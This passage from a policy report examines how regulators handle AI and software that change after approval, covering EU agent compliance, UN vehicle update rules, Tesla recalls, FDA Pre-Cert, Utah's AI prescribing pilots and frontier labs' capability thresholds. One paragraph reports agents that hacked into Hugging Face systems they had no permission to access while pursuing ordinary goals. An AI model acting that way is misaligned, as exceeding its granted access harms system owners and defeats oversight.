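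The remedy Nannini and colleagues propose starts with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it receives and sends, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The provider then works out which laws apply to each item, as part of a twelve-step compliance process. Nannini and colleagues consider this more useful than debating what type of agent it is, because agents with nearly identical designs can be subject to very different legal requirements. A customer-service agent that handles refunds mainly has to meet transparency and data protection rules, but it may be high-risk if it also contributes to decisions about credit.

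They also discuss restricting the agent's permissions outside the language model. An instruction such as "do not use applicant files" works only if the model follows it. If the company's file server denies the agent access, the agent cannot use those files through that server even if its behaviour changes. This would have prevented the hiring in the accounts department, and it would help enforce a vendor's written exclusion of high-risk uses.

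Limiting permissions helps less with the recruiting agent, because it needs the applicant files to do its job and became biased while using only the access it was supposed to have. To detect such bias, the provider could regularly run the same 200 test CVs through two copies of the agent, one with its current notes and one with the notes erased. If the first copy ranked applicants with career breaks much lower than the second did, the provider could trace the change to the notes and delete them. Results vary somewhat from run to run, so the provider would have to repeat the test several times.

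The inventory also becomes outdated when someone connects the agent to a new system. It is hard to complete for an agent that can browse the web or write and run its own code, because the single entry "runs code" covers an almost unlimited number of actions. Nannini and colleagues identify open-ended code execution as a particular risk, and a provider may have to restrict it before an inventory is useful.

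Their paper is less convincing on how far an agent might depart from its assigned purpose. In a footnote, they dismiss as science fiction a system that changes its own goals or intended domain of use without outside control. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did not need to rewrite their goals in any deep sense to get into systems they had no permission to access. An agent that pursues an ordinary goal by unexpected means can be just as hard for a regulator to classify as one that changes its goals.

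There is still little official guidance on agents. When Nannini and colleagues published their paper in April 2026, the Commission's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents or changes in behaviour at run time. The draft guidelines a month later covered connected agents but not drift. According to Uuk, the advisory forum that represents companies and civil society under the Act discussed agents in November as a possible topic for future work.

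## Certifying the company that makes the updates: vehicle software and the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot

A regulator that has no time to examine every update can examine the company that makes them. If the company tests its changes well and can tell which ones matter, the regulator can leave most decisions to it and check a sample of them. UN vehicle rules have applied this idea to software since 2021. The FDA tried a more ambitious version for medical software in its Pre-Cert pilot from 2017 to 2022, then concluded that it was impractical under existing law.

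### The carmaker's certificate

In countries that apply the UN rules, a carmaker generally needs type approval before it can sell a model. An approval authority checks a sample vehicle against separate rules for steering, brakes and other systems, and the approval then covers every vehicle of that type. Every model has to pass, so an update seldom raises the question of whether a car belongs in a different risk tier. The update does call for reassessment, because the earlier test results may no longer describe the car.

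UN Regulation No. 156 adds a check on the company. The original text, which appears in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, requires a maker to have a software update management system, meaning documented procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. An authority assesses these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. It can check the company again at any time and withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements. A maker needs a certificate to get a new type approval under the regulation, but its existing approvals remain valid if the certificate expires.

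The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that this is very different from conventional vehicle regulation because its auditors review management systems and interview the people involved. The EU began phasing in the requirement in July 2022. Since July 2026, the requirement has covered new complete vehicles whose makers send out updates that affect approved characteristics. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, says in *Software updates* that it continuously verifies compliance using information from the manufacturer, so the check depends partly on how open the company is.

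### The number that links software to an approval

The regulation also uses an RX Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN, to link a car's software to the approvals it affects. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation. Steering comes under Regulation No. 79, so in an example from the certification company UL Solutions, the identifier for steering software starts with "RX79" and continues with the maker's own number for the software.

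An inspector can read the RXSWIN through the car's diagnostic port. The maker keeps a register of the software versions that belong to each RXSWIN, along with their checksums, which are short codes calculated from the files and used to detect changes.

The RXSWIN changes only when an update leads to an extended or new type approval, so a car could receive ten updates that its maker considers harmless and keep the same number. An inspector who reads it learns what the maker decided about the updates, but not how much the software has changed.

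Originally, makers could declare their software versions to the authority instead of using RXSWINs. Amendments to the regulation became binding on 4 June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). Under a working-group paper's interpretation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, the amended regulation requires an RXSWIN for every approval that the maker assesses during updates, unless the maker plans no software updates for that system.

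Access to the register is less settled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures* records that Japan has asked the working group whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval should be able to see it. If they cannot, an authority in another country could read a car's RXSWIN but not look up the software it identifies.

### One over-the-air update

Suppose a maker has retrained the camera model that finds lane markings, so that its cars stay in lane better in heavy rain. It wants to send the new model wirelessly to 100,000 cars. ICAT's *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024), an Indian test agency's guide that draws heavily on UN guidance, describes how a maker should handle such an update. Together with the regulation's own requirements, the process is roughly this:

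1. The maker makes sure that it has a valid certificate and a type approval for its update process.
2. It identifies every system the update could affect. The camera model guides the steering, but the emergency brakes may use it too.
3. It assesses whether the update affects any type approval. It must consider whether the update alters a parameter the authority used to approve the system, adds or enables a function, makes the approval file out of date, or means that the test results no longer cover the car.
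4. If the update has no effect on any approval, the maker can go ahead without contacting the authority, but must document the change. The RXSWIN stays the same.
5. If the update may affect an approval, the maker contacts the authority, which can ask for more tests before it extends the approval or refuses. An extension means a new RXSWIN.
6. The maker lists the individual cars that should get the update and checks that their last known hardware and software are compatible with it.
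7. It makes information about the update's purpose and effects available to users, then installs it. Each car must have enough power to finish, and nobody may drive it during installation if that would be unsafe. If the installation fails, the car has to go back to its old software or enter a safe state.
8. The authority later audits a sample of the maker's records.

The third step is hardest when the software is a machine-learning model. A retrained model might stay within every limit in the approval file, such as the strongest sideways force the steering may produce, and still react differently from the old model to a worn lane marking that no test included. The maker could argue that no approved parameter has changed, and the authority could answer that its test results came from a different model. The authority has the better argument, since the regulation specifically mentions test results.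 But the maker assesses the update first, so the authority may never get to make that argument. Under the AI Act, providers of hiring software will also be the first to assess their own updates.

The regulation offers some protection against bio-creep, because the maker has to consider both functions that were absent when the authority approved the vehicle type and changes since the car was registered.

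It also requires makers to look for effects on connected systems. In Schnurr's example of four linked hospital systems, nobody was clearly required to do this. It is easier in a car, where one company is responsible for the whole vehicle, but ICAT accepts that a maker can find only so many of these connections.

Auditing a sample will miss some mistakes. Suppose a maker releases 200 updates in a year and wrongly treats five as harmless. If the authority picks 20 records at random, it has about a 41% chance of picking at least one of the five, and it would still have to recognise the error. It could improve its chances by concentrating on updates to steering and braking. ICAT also suggests checks on production and on vehicles in the market, particularly where a maker chose not to report an update.

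### Tesla's Autopilot recall

The United States has no type approval for cars. Makers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks afterwards, as RDW explains in a comparison of the two systems. That regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigates possible defects once cars are on the road.

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering, and the driver has to keep watching the road. Tesla checked for this by detecting whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, but some drivers found the check easy to get around, according to AgriNews (2023). NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021 that focused on 322 crashes.

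On 12 December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall for all its models with any version of Autopilot. According to NHTSA, the company said the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was an over-the-air software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, of which 2,007,492, or 98.8%, had received the update by the end of 2025. Few recalls that require a workshop visit could be expected to reach so many cars.

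Those figures show only that Tesla installed the update. In April 2024 NHTSA completed its original investigation, described in its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), and opened a "recall query" into whether the remedy was adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the agency cited at least 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. The agency had also tested the update with the camera covered and found no difference in when the car began to warn the driver.

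The camera test is stronger evidence than the crash count. Twenty crashes among two million cars could fit a remedy that worked well, a little or not at all, because the count does not account for how far people drove with Autopilot before and after the update. The test shows directly that, in one situation where a driver might not be paying attention, the warnings started no sooner than before the update.

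According to Auto Dealer Today, drivers also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could later reverse it. A car could therefore count as repaired while its driver used the old settings. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had left out of the recall later updates that seemed related to the same concerns. UN Regulation No. 156 would have required Tesla to record the purpose of each update and whether it had sought approval, though this would not necessarily have made the updates better.

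The query appears to be still open in December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began.

NHTSA has since begun to look at self-certification itself in the case of Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. After certifying that the car met all applicable federal safety standards, Tesla put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards did not apply. In Europe, the authority would have to resolve such questions before approving the car.

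### Monitoring a driving system on Dutch roads

Approving a system in advance takes time, and its performance in use still has to be checked. In April 2026 RDW gave Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised its first European approval. The system can steer, brake and accelerate while the driver watches. The Next Web (2026) connects the approval to Tesla's sales argument that software updates make its cars more capable as they age.

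The Dutch authority, RDW, examined the system for more than 18 months. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own on test tracks and public roads. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with the system in Europe, and compared test cars that had FSD Supervised with recent Teslas that did not. Its specialists checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed the company's statistical analysis.

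European rules require the manufacturer of a driver-assistance system to report on it every year once it is in use. For FSD Supervised, RDW has temporarily made the reports monthly, and it can investigate further or impose measures on Tesla if it finds a problem in the data. RDW has thus increased its supervision while the system remains legally classified as driver assistance, with the driver still responsible.

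By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". This is encouraging but limited evidence. If incidents happened at random, on average once every 8 million kilometres, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 24 million. Fatal crashes in Europe are many times rarer than that, so the record cannot yet show whether the system makes them more or less likely. RDW also does not define a relevant incident or state how many of the kilometres people drove with the system on.

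The results also do not transfer easily between markets. RDW warns that the European and American versions of FSD Supervised differ, so a safety record in the United States, good or bad, does not establish how the Dutch version will perform. After a large update, the data from the 24 million kilometres would also partly reflect an old version.

### The FDA's plan to appraise developers

The FDA launched its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program in July 2017. It reasoned that much of what a company submits for review, such as how it tests code and tracks faults, is the same for all its products, so the agency could assess the company once and then focus on what was specific to each device.

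FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes the four parts of the plan:

1. The FDA would appraise the company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence".
2. It would decide whether a particular product needed premarket review at all.
3. If so, the product would get a shorter review than usual.
4. Data from real use would then have to confirm that the product remained safe and effective.

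Two similar products could therefore have faced different amounts of review because different companies made them. This would have departed sharply from tiers based on intended purpose.

Nine organisations took part, ranging from Apple, Samsung and Johnson & Johnson to Tidepool, a small non-profit that makes diabetes software. The FDA kept the number below ten because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more parties for the same information.

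### How the FDA tested the idea

*The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes two ways the FDA tested the approach. In the first, FDA staff went back to applications they had already reviewed and considered whether an appraisal summary could replace some of the usual software documents. Reviewers could use either a short statement that the FDA had certified the company, if nobody expected them to look further, or a full report that they studied in depth. Summaries of medium length raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. Reviewers apparently had to either accept the company's certification outright or examine the evidence again, and examining it again would save little time.

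In the second test, volunteers submitted new products through the De Novo route, which is for devices without a predicate. The FDA planned to compare its normal review with a "mock" package combining the company appraisal and a shortened product review. Every product still had to pass the normal review, so the test put no patients at extra risk.

The FDA also collected 250 indicators and metrics that could show whether a company was doing well, and grouped them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version). It found such results more informative than written procedures alone, which seems right, since a company may not follow its own procedures.

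But most of these categories measure the quality of the software more than that of its medical judgements. A diagnostic model can run without a fault and still miss patients who have the disease. Data from real use were supposed to show how good those judgements were, but in 2020 the FDA reported that it needed more testing to understand how health benefits would appear in those data.

### Why the pilot ended

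The FDA concluded in September 2022 that the approach was not practical under its existing powers. Some of the obstacles came from the law:

- The agency had to limit formal use of the new approach to De Novo products. With only nine participants, few devices were available to test.
- When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it sets special controls, which later devices of the same type must also meet. Controls designed for the pilot would have applied to competitors' devices too, including those from companies the FDA had never appraised.
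- It could not require participants to supply information beyond what the law already demanded. They volunteered a great deal, but in forms that were hard to compare.

Other difficulties would have remained even with a new law. The FDA had started the appraisals without fixed criteria to avoid settling on a method too early, and the results were too vague to support decisions about products. More seriously, the FDA could not yet identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. For moderate-risk devices as a whole, it found that an appraisal could not replace a review of each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity. It considered these reviews especially valuable for novel and higher-risk devices.

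Many in the field had praised the idea, RAPS reported. But one expert had warned early on that the FDA lacked the legal authority for it, and felt vindicated.

Brian Pate, a medical-software consultant, also raised a practical objection in a message to a safety mailing list titled *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program* (the title should refer to the FDA). Pate (2022) thought companies might be able to make some simple changes without review, but argued that such changes can have unintended effects and that developers differ widely in their skill at limiting those effects. That variation supports appraising companies, since a regulator would want to know which ones have the skill. It also makes a mistaken appraisal harmful, because a weak developer with a certificate would get less scrutiny than it needs.

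In its report, the FDA defended the principle of certifying companies and asked for a new law. It argued that consistently good development produces safe software, and that continuously checking a company's methods could work better than rereading the same descriptions in each application. Companies could also fix faults and security holes faster. The new route would supplement the existing ones, and product reviews could focus on clinical results and security.

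This narrower proposal is easier to defend than the original because it keeps the product reviews that the FDA found most useful. But the report does not show that good methods are linked to safe products. The FDA did not report comparing the safety records of companies with strong and weak appraisals, and nine volunteer companies would have been too few for a reliable comparison. The agency has since relied on predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law three months after the report.

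### Company checks beside product checks

The UN certificate and Pre-Cert both let a regulator spend less time on companies it trusts, but misjudging a company would have had wider consequences under Pre-Cert. A carmaker's certificate supplements the type approval, so if the certificate expires, the authority still has its tests of the steering and brakes. Under Pre-Cert, the appraisal of a company would have supplied part of the evidence for every product it made. If the FDA had later found that the company tested its software badly, it would have had to reconsider all of those products.

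Vehicle authorities also have more to check an update against. The UN's steering rules specify what to measure, so a maker and an authority can often agree on whether a change affects the result. Medical software has no common set of tests that covers both a lung scan and a sepsis alarm. A review of Epic's sepsis model might have caught the problem with billing codes, but an audit of how the company wrote and released its code could easily have missed it.

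The vehicle scheme's advantage weakens as cars rely more on machine learning. No list of fixed tests covers everything a system like FSD Supervised may meet in city traffic, so RDW needed 18 months of its own testing and now asks for monthly data. Tesla's procedures for sending out updates could not replace the testing or the data.

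## Supervision that loosens with experience: Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Utah gradually relaxes its supervision of AI that prescribes drugs, whereas the Dutch vehicle authority stepped up its supervision of Tesla's driving system after approving it. In Utah's pilots, doctors check every prescription the software writes for its first patients, then check fewer as cases accumulate. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions on these terms, and Nolla Health's AI has written new ones for acne since 5 October 2026.

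### Altered rules for one product

Prescribing normally requires a licence, which software cannot hold. Utah gets round this with a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under altered rules for a limited time. The state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how an existing rule applies to a specific AI product, but only together with the agency that regulates the field, which for prescribing is the Division of Professional Licensing.

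The first prescribing agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), was signed in October 2025, although its title calls it a draft. In it, the division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or against the physician named on a renewal, as long as the company complies with the agreement. Patients who are harmed can still sue, and privacy law still applies.

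Utah cannot waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The pilots therefore depend partly on the FDA not intervening.

Each agreement effectively creates a risk tier for a single product. The state accepts limited evidence at the start and relies on close monitoring to provide the rest, an approach the FDA is considering for generative AI devices.

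### Doctronic's renewals

Doctronic's pilot has run since January 2026. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose. Under the agreement, a renewal goes like this:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one, the case goes to a physician.
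3. The AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and overdue blood tests.
4. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the prescription goes to the pharmacy, marked as AI-generated. Otherwise a physician takes over.

The pharmacist can also refer any renewal to one of Doctronic's physicians, and the patient can ask for one at any point.

The list attached to the agreement permits more than 170 drugs and excludes controlled substances. It includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, flecainide for irregular heartbeats, and levothyroxine, whose dose doctors normally adjust by blood test. These entries seem to conflict with Medical Economics (2026), which describes the pilot as excluding higher-risk medications and drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring.

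### Nolla's three stages

Nolla's pilot is narrower. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that it covers mild to moderate acne and that the AI may prescribe only topical treatments. Anything else goes to the company's clinicians. Patients must be adults living in Utah, and they fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. They pay from $4.99 a month, and *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives the same price.

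These limits stay the same as supervision loosens. The table compares the stages in Doctronic's agreement with those Nolla announced in a blog post, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes at length.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians check every prescription before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two physicians each |
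| A physician checks every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| A physician checks a sample | 5–10% each month | 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect |
| Conditions for moving on | Measures to report, but no pass marks | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, written state approval |

Nolla's first stage must also last at least four weeks and its second at least eight, which gives slower side effects some time to appear. Accounts differ slightly on where the second stage ends. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, told KSL that it covers about 500 patients after the first 100, which would make 600 in all.

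The state seems to have become stricter between agreements. Doctronic has to report how often its physicians agree with the AI, but its agreement with the state sets no minimum rate. A third prescribing pilot, with a company called Legion, requires agreement rates above 98% and then 99% before it can advance, according to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

### What a clean record can show

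Suppose Nolla's AI gets through its first 100 patients without a serious error. A system that made such errors in 1% of cases would have a 37% chance of doing the same (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the record cannot rule out an error rate of 1%. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, one looks for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − highest plausible rate)ⁿ = 0.05

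Here n is the number of cases. The answer is close to 3 divided by n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Cases without a serious error | Point in the pilots | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | End of Nolla's first stage | 3% |
| 250 | End of Doctronic's first stage | 1.2% |
| 500 | End of Nolla's second stage | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | End of Doctronic's second stage | 0.24% |

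An error rate of 0.6% would mean 60 serious errors among 10,000 patients. That may be tolerable for acne creams, where a serious error is unlikely to do lasting damage, but it would be much harder to accept for blood thinners.

The calculation assumes that the cases are alike, but the drugs on Doctronic's list fall into at least nine classes, from eye drops to heart medicines. If 250 patients were spread evenly across nine classes, each class would have about 28, and finding no errors in 28 cases is compatible with an error rate of about 10%. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the first stage as covering 250 renewals in each drug class, which would be a far stronger test, but the signed agreement specifies 250 patients.

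In the first stage, two physicians approve each of Nolla's prescriptions before the patient gets it, so they should stop a dangerous one before it causes an adverse event. "No serious adverse events" at this stage is therefore a result for the AI and two doctors working together. The agreement rate is a better measure of the AI itself, but five disagreements in 100 cases would still meet the 95% pass mark, and the true disagreement rate could then be about 10%. The pass mark also counts a disagreement over two similar creams the same as a missed allergy, unless someone grades the disagreements.

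The AI's own record begins in the second stage, when patients receive what it prescribed. The third stage is good for spotting large changes in the AI's performance but can easily miss small ones. If Nolla wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month, a physician would review 100 of them. If the AI got worse and physicians began to disagree with 6% of its decisions instead of 3%, the sample would contain about six disagreements instead of three. But even at the old rate, about one month in 12 would have six or more.

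### A new model after patient 300

Suppose Nolla replaces the model behind its app after patient 300, partway through the second stage, and nothing serious has gone wrong. If the count continues, the company reaches patient 500 with a highest plausible error rate of 0.6%. But the new model has handled only 200 of those patients, so its own rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. No physician has checked any of its prescriptions before a patient received them.

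Some of the evidence from the first 300 patients would still apply. Their cases tested the identity check, the questionnaire, the route to a physician and the pharmacies' handling of AI prescriptions, none of which the new model changes. But they provide little evidence of whether the new model can tell acne from conditions that look like it.

Nolla could recover part of the lost evidence with little work by running the stored questionnaires and face scans of all 300 patients through the new model. If the new model gave the same answer as the old one in 285 cases, physicians would need to look closely at only 15. This would work less well for Doctronic, because its AI holds a conversation and a new model might ask a question that the patient never answered in the stored transcript. Even for Nolla, 300 clean replays would only lower the highest plausible rate to 1%, and they would not show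 how patients responded to a different cream.

Doctronic's agreement does not specify whether the earlier record still counts after an update. Updates are expected, since the attached proposal includes a promise to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and to update safety settings regularly. But the stages don't require the company to return to an earlier stage after an update, or to specifically report a new model. The monthly reports must include "technology assessments", and the state could use that requirement to ask about new models.

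The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Nolla, requires the company to follow the methods and safety protocols in its proposal. All parties must approve any change to the proposal in signed writing. Replacing the model therefore needs the state's consent if the proposal names the model, but Nolla could argue that it doesn't if the proposal describes only the service. The simplest fix would be a clause that restarts the first stage whenever the underlying model is replaced, unless the state agrees otherwise.

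The agreement is much clearer about new uses. Nolla may not use it for any service outside the proposal, so it would need a change to the proposal or a new agreement to prescribe birth control, which it is exploring, or to include patients aged 13 and up, as Fadul hopes to do one day. Like the FDA with its predetermined change control plans, Utah watches a system's purpose more closely than its model.

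### Who can stop a pilot, and the results so far

Either the state office or Doctronic can end their agreement at any time and for any reason. If the company breaks its obligations, the office can first demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. Nolla says it needs the state's written approval to move to a new stage, so officials can also keep it at its current stage.

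The state's medical licensing board has no such power. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter strongly recommending that the state suspend Doctronic's pilot, but the pilot continued. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), an article by a health law firm, describes the letter and notes that incidents reported in the pilot were rated from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

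Results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot came out in May. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI generally agreed with physicians, but the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. That gives them an interest in the pilot's success, and they may also come to expect the AI to be right. The state has since begun an independent review.

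The pilot was still in its first stage at that point. By the agreement's count, this means fewer than 250 patients in five months, or under 50 a month. At that pace the second stage would take more than 20 months. The agreement runs for 12 months from its signing in October 2025, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, so even with the extension it would end before the company reached the third stage. Unless demand grows, the pilot will not produce the evidence that its stages require.

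Before the pilot, Doctronic relied on a study, co-written by its chief executive, of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. These results are encouraging, but choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription no longer suits a patient.

Nolla could not finish its second stage before 28 December 2026, given the minimum durations. Fadul told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but that total means little without the number the AI got wrong.

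Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that Utah launched its October pilots with outside evaluators. Nolla's agreement provides for state-vetted auditors and for sharing de-identified patient data with them. Outside auditing addresses the main weakness in Doctronic's figures. It will matter more as the programme grows, since Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, counts three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans or drugs without human review.

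### The dispute over renewals

Much of the argument is about whether renewing a prescription is routine. Doctronic's proposal treats it as largely administrative work, which doctors often do without speaking to the patient. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, replies that a renewal often calls for individual judgement about whether the patient's condition has changed, blood tests are overdue or a new drug interacts with the old one. It cites a *New England Journal of Medicine* article about the pilot by Sara Gerke and colleagues. Public Citizen also objects that the stages reduce human review to occasional checks.

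Both descriptions fit some renewals. Renewing a hay fever tablet that a patient has taken for years needs little thought, while renewing flecainide may require a heart trace. Both drugs are on Doctronic's list and go through the same stages. A better design would loosen supervision drug by drug, starting with those where a mistake does the least harm. A pharmacist still sees every AI renewal and knows it came from the AI, but usually lacks the patient's full record.

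The AI may lack that record too. Officials replied to the board's letter within a day, pointing to the cases that the AI passes to physicians. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the health record held by the patient's usual doctor. It compared the benefits of access with the information that American clinicians actually have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair as long as the AI is as good as a clinician at noticing missing information. Zach Boyd, director of the state's AI office, told KSL that the state also involved licensing board members in developing Nolla's pilot.

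The companies and the state answer most of these objections by pointing to problems with the current system. Stanford HAI's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reports that associations of physicians and pharmacists said AI "should NOT be making care decisions", but accepts that the problems the pilot is meant to address are real. Many patients cannot easily reach or afford a doctor, and doctors get no pay for renewals requested by email. Someone who runs out of blood-pressure pills and waits three weeks for an appointment is also at risk. Fadul similarly argues that dermatologists' time is better spent on melanoma than on acne.

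This is the best argument for the pilots, but Doctronic's pilot is poorly designed to test it. The company will measure how quickly patients get renewals and how satisfied they are. The agreement includes no comparison group of patients who seek renewals in the usual way, so the pilot cannot show whether the AI's patients miss fewer doses or end up in hospital less often.

### A draft law based on review

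On 24 November 2026 the state published draft language for a law on clinical AI, which it hopes to put to the 2027 legislature. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a blog post, sets out three classes:

- An assistive system suggests, and takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides.
- A directive system follows a protocol approved in advance and acts first, and a provider reviews the case afterwards.
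- An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses, treats patients or writes prescriptions, and nobody meaningfully reviews what it does.

Review counts as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific person before it reaches them. Nolla's app would therefore seem to be assistive for its first 100 patients. From patient 101 it would be directive or autonomous, because a physician's review a week later doesn't meet the definition. The product would change tier because physicians had stopped checking prescriptions first, even though its model and purpose stayed the same. Tiers based on intended purpose would miss this change, which matters more here than most software updates.

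### Permissions that expire or follow the data

Utah's agreements expire unless the company persuades the regulator to continue them. An FDA authorisation generally lasts until the agency or the maker acts to end it, so if the evidence is poor, the agency must build a case for withdrawal.

The same idea could work for a full authorisation. The regulator would grant it for, say, two years, specify the evidence it wanted, and let the authorisation lapse if that evidence was missing or inadequate. A new underlying model could bring the expiry date forward. Gerke and colleagues considered provisional authorisation in 2020 and thought no regulator had the resources to run it at full scale. Utah's version is a small trial with few patients and no long-established users who would suffer if the permission ended. It has not yet shown whether officials would let a popular service lapse.

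Expiry still leaves long gaps between decisions. The alternative is to let the amount of supervision follow a running estimate of risk. Suppose Utah required physicians to check every prescription in advance unless the highest plausible rate of serious errors was below 1%:

1. After about 300 clean cases, the estimate falls below 1% and the AI may prescribe first.
2. A serious error in the next case raises the estimate to about 1.6%, and checks in advance resume.
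3. The estimate falls below 1% again after about 475 cases in total, if there are no more errors.
4. A new model starts from zero, perhaps with some credit for replayed cases.

Unlike Doctronic's stages, which only loosen supervision, this rule could also tighten it again without negotiation. It would also resolve the question about patient 300. The estimate would have to give old cases less weight, or years of good results would hide a recent decline.

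Doctronic's agreement contains no such rule, although the monthly figures it requires could feed one. The closest evidence comes from simulations by Feng and colleagues, in which rules for approving updates controlled bad approvals as long as the patient population stayed the same. A running estimate would have the same problem with drift. It would also depend on continued checks for errors, and Doctronic's agreement allows physicians to review a sample of only 5% of renewals. At that rate, a new model would need 6,000 renewals to accumulate 300 reviewed cases without errors, unless physicians went back to checking every renewal.

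## Frontier developers' capability thresholds and repeated testing

Utah's pilots license a service, so a company could replace the underlying model and arguably keep its place in the scheme. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their strictest safeguards on what the model itself can do. Before a release, the developer tests whether the model could, for example, help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. If it could, the safeguards apply regardless of what customers want to use the model for.

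When tiers are based on capability instead of intended purpose, reassessing a model can change its tier. A hiring tool classified by its purpose stays in its tier however well it ranks applicants, but a general-purpose model can move up a tier if new tests show it has become much better at hacking. The EU's tier for models with systemic risk is also meant to reflect capability, but it relies mainly on training compute as a stand-in.

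The companies wrote these tiers themselves. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first policy based on it that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with such policies.

### The three frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. The Google row in the table follows version 3.0, from September 2025, but version 3.1 merged the last two risks.

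| | Abilities covered | Safeguards | What prompts new tests or analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Filters on dangerous answers, vetted access and protection against theft; much wider internal monitoring for automated research | Release of a significantly more capable model; an internal model with significantly greater risks; a report on all public models every 3–6 months |
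| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", during development too | A new frontier model; a much more capable agent; a major new feature; an unexpectedly large gain from a small update |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Protection against theft; limits on use, supported by a written safety case | Regular tests with early-warning scores; extra tests after an exceptional gain |

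Unlike OpenAI's list, Anthropic's four thresholds do not include cyberattacks, so an improvement in hacking could move an OpenAI model to a higher tier but would not by itself move an Anthropic model. Anthropic says its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and it deals with other concerns elsewhere.

The thresholds also describe real-world abilities, which no test measures directly. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is a model that can stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, so that a team with millions of dollars could develop a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. Testers can't have a team try to build such a weapon, so they use safer substitutes, such as exams and partial tasks, and judge what the results imply.

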